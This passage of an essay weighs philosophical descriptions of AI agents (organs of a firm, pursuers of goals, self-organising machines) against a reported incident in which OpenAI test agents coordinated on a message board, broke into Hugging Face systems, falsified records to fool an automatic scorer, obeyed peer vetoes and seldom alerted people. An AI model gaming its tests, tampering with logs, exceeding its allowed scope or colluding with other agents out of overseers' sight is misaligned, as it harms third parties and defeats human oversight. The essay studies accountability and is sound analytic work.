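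The organ description would also have predicted that the same model would behave differently in another arrangement, and this is its best success. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests on ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions that its customers get. In these tests, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. The result comes from a single benchmark and OpenAI has an obvious interest in it, but it is what we would expect if the fault lay largely in the arrangement.

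The organ description wouldn't have led anyone to expect a message board. A failing kidney filters less blood, but it doesn't communicate with other kidneys. An organologist could answer with autoimmune disease, in which immune cells signal to one another, multiply and attack healthy tissue, while doctors still regard the immune system as part of the body. This is a good comparison for the agents' coordination, but not for how they treated their own records, because a diseased organ can cause a misleading blood test but doesn't do so in order to pass it. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries, apparently all in small tests. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and seldom reasoned about deceiving people.

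On this description, OpenAI and the managers who ran the tests are responsible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on management's decisions and the design of the model's environment, risk building the company's defence for it. Canguilhem made a very similar complaint about decision-makers who hide behind the anonymity of the machine.

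The law, too, mostly treats the company as responsible. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official: "The lawyers aren’t coming for the model; they’re coming for your company." California sued OpenAI on 16 November over inadequate testing and safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state alleges that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. It also alleges that when an agent escaped again on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims.

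But a company can be responsible for something that isn't its organ. Dog owners, for example, often have to pay for what their dogs do, even though dogs have goals of their own. So the lawsuits are compatible with the organ description but don't support it over rival descriptions.

### Agents pursuing goals

People who describe agents as pursuing goals would start with the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model across many attempts, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed there as one of the others. The chance that an agent took part could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it. One would expect both findings if the agents were trying to pass and looked for another way when the intended one failed, as the coding agent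 did when it couldn't download the library.

The agents would probably pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test as well. If they had learned that OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, most would presumably have submitted the calculated answer and had little reason to attack anyone. Nobody has run this experiment, but one agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others, seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once nothing there appeared to help with the test it had been set. Its run ended soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

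Many agents put their own runs at risk so that others could learn about the scorer. This fits poorly with another natural prediction, that agents would protect themselves because they need to survive to reach their goals. One agent agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its commitment because the result would help hundreds. The first agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it seems to have done so.

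The agent gave up less than it seems, since it had already seen the calculated answer and thought that the scorer would disqualify it anyway. But some agents also set up programs to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, when the information could help only others. Their goal can't just have been to pass their own tasks. It may have been something wider, such as beating the scorer, or they may have learned to help other agents because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. One can fit either goal to the record afterwards, just as an organologist can find a disease that fits the record.

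The goal description also leaves out why the agents had impossible tasks and what their training had rewarded. It does make it natural to hold the agents responsible. One of them noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A person who wrote that would be to blame. But nobody can fine an agent, and OpenAI protected other people without punishing anything when it encrypted the research model and restricted access to it.

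Some offences require intent or knowledge, and McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that these are hard to prove where AI is involved. Speakers on the panel that Keith covered also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. If only the agent recognised that an act was forbidden, a court may find nobody guilty under a law that requires such knowledge. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, sensibly distinguishes between people, who set the goals and supply the means, and agents, which decide how to reach those goals. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that corporate liability suits this case but doesn't cover agents with no owner.

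### Organisation among machines

Hui's account of machines that organise others comes closer to describing the board than the idea of a diseased organ or a pursuer of goals, although he was writing mainly about what platforms do to people. Within days, the agents had customs that no person had designed. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep from disturbing one another's experiments. When a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't reply, a teammate hesitated to replace it because only the responsible agent was supposed to write there. The teammate looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The responsible agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

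Some customs spread by copying. At least two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. No other agent left a message in the first mailbox, but others copied the second. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Within about an hour, another agent introduced cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages come from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had signed 429 messages. Hui calls this sort of process, in which an accident changes the rules, "recursivity".

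If machines were organising themselves, one would expect their customs to outlast the agents that started them. This happened on a small scale. The agent that founded the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and took up signing. This should make an organologist uncomfortable, because Stiegler made it central to his account of human beings that memory held in artefacts lets people inherit from others they have never met, and on the board agents inherited from other agents in this way. Stiegler could reply that everything the agents knew about vetoes and signatures came from the human record, but by his own account people's knowledge also comes from a record that they didn't write.

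The agents' organisation is easy to overstate. Some agents ignored the holds, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. By 13 July, they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. Their customs depended on machines that OpenAI was running, and the attack dwindled once many runs stopped. Someone who expected the agents to organise could hardly have predicted how they would do it. Still, even a vague expectation might have helped on 27 June, when staff had seen a message board but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't realise what it meant.

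This description is the least helpful about responsibility, because if order arises by itself among machines, nobody in particular brought it about. The best reply is that somebody maintains the conditions in which it arises. In July that was the firm that had launched tens of thousands of agents with a shared service. But this reply depends on asking who maintains an arrangement, which is a question from organology.

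### What an organologist could be wrong about

Some of general organology can't be refuted by anything an agent does. Its advice to study people, artefacts and institutions together is a method, so an agent's behaviour can't prove it false. Behaviour also can't show that an agent isn't organised inorganic matter, because that class concerns what a thing is made of. But calling an agent an organ of a firm implies that it serves the ends of the firm or of some other human group, and that people can replace it. Stiegler also claims that machines can't decide. The table extends these claims to agents and lists observations that would weigh against them.

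| Observation | Why it would count against the description | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep themselves running when nobody supports them | An organ works only as part of its whole | Not in July, when the attack collapsed as runs ended; tests in 2025 found some of the skills for it |
| Agents keep norms that serve no human group | People's arrangements give a technical organ its function | Partly: the vetoes and signatures served the agents for some days, but the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test |
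| Agents hand customs on to later agents without people | Stiegler thinks that people inherit in this way | Yes, briefly, on OpenAI's machines |
| Agents turn down an end as well as a means | Stiegler says machines calculate but can't decide | Rarely: one agent refused to join, and a few limited what they did |
| People can't stop or replace the agents | A firm can exchange one technical organ for another | No, though OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, nine days after they got into Hugging Face's production systems |
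| Agents work for nobody | An organ belongs to some whole | Not in July; Lopez raises the possibility |

In one of the few refusals, an agent that had found a way to send email asked the board for consent to write politely to the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agents' instructions were about attacking a program and presumably didn't mention email, so the veto looks like a judge's decision in a case that the statute didn't foresee. If Stiegler objected that the agent only repeated a rule from its training, he would need to show what a new judge adds, since she also applies what she learned.

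The judgement was strange, because the agent that vetoed the email had apparently found the credentials for the attack. But even a bad interpretation is an interpretation, so the case counts slightly against Stiegler's general claim. It counts less against describing the agents as organs, because an organ that sometimes interprets its instructions could still serve the firm.

The norms are more of a problem for that description. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents to pass by fraud, and by 11 July, agents were using the board to coordinate work that harmed both OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and in none of them did it do so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. For those few days, the agents weren't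 serving OpenAI's ends, though a few days on one test are probably not enough to show that they aren't its organs. If agents on ordinary jobs obeyed another agent's HOLD over their user's instructions, and kept doing so after OpenAI had trained them not to, that would be strong evidence against the description.

An experiment could help separate the three descriptions. OpenAI could train one copy of a model with rewards for collaborating and another without them, then give both impossible tasks and a shared place to write. If only the first copy built message boards, this would favour the organ description, because the behaviour would come from how the firm made its agents. If both did, it would favour the view that machines organise themselves when they can communicate. To test the goal description, OpenAI could truthfully tell some of the agents that no program would read their transcripts.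 If that description is right, those agents should lose interest in the scorer.

### When questions are a good defence

An organologist could object that this treats a framework as if it were a hypothesis. A single odd case doesn't refute a framework such as ecology, which people judge by whether it leads them to ask good questions. Organology does fairly well by that standard. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were effective and how well the company was investigating. An organologist would probably have asked about these first. OpenAI's own report answers some of these questions, and its account of rewards in training explains the board better than the agents' stated reasons do.

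Organology also raises the question of whether the investigators were proletarianized. They had to accept much of GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, because nobody could have read so many transcripts in six days. The model produced well over a thousand pages, and they think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. The three of them are experienced researchers who lacked time to read, so they haven't been proletarianized, but a firm's staff might be if they never read transcripts. Someone who thinks only about the agents' goals has less reason to ask who will still be able to check the agents in five years.

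The defence is fair when somebody uses organology to decide what to investigate, though other frameworks can raise questions too. For example, the investigators discovered the imaginary check by asking what the agents were trying to achieve. The defence isn't fair when somebody uses the word "organ" as an answer, such as to assure a customer that an agent has no aims worth worrying about. It also doesn't protect Stiegler's claim that machines can't decide, because that claim is about what machines do.

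The defence is also weak if the diagnosis always comes after the event. Learning in August that an organ had been diseased would not have helped OpenAI's on-call staff, who had to decide on 27 June whether to stop a run. They might have decided differently if somebody had asked that day what the agents' notes were for and who was reading them.
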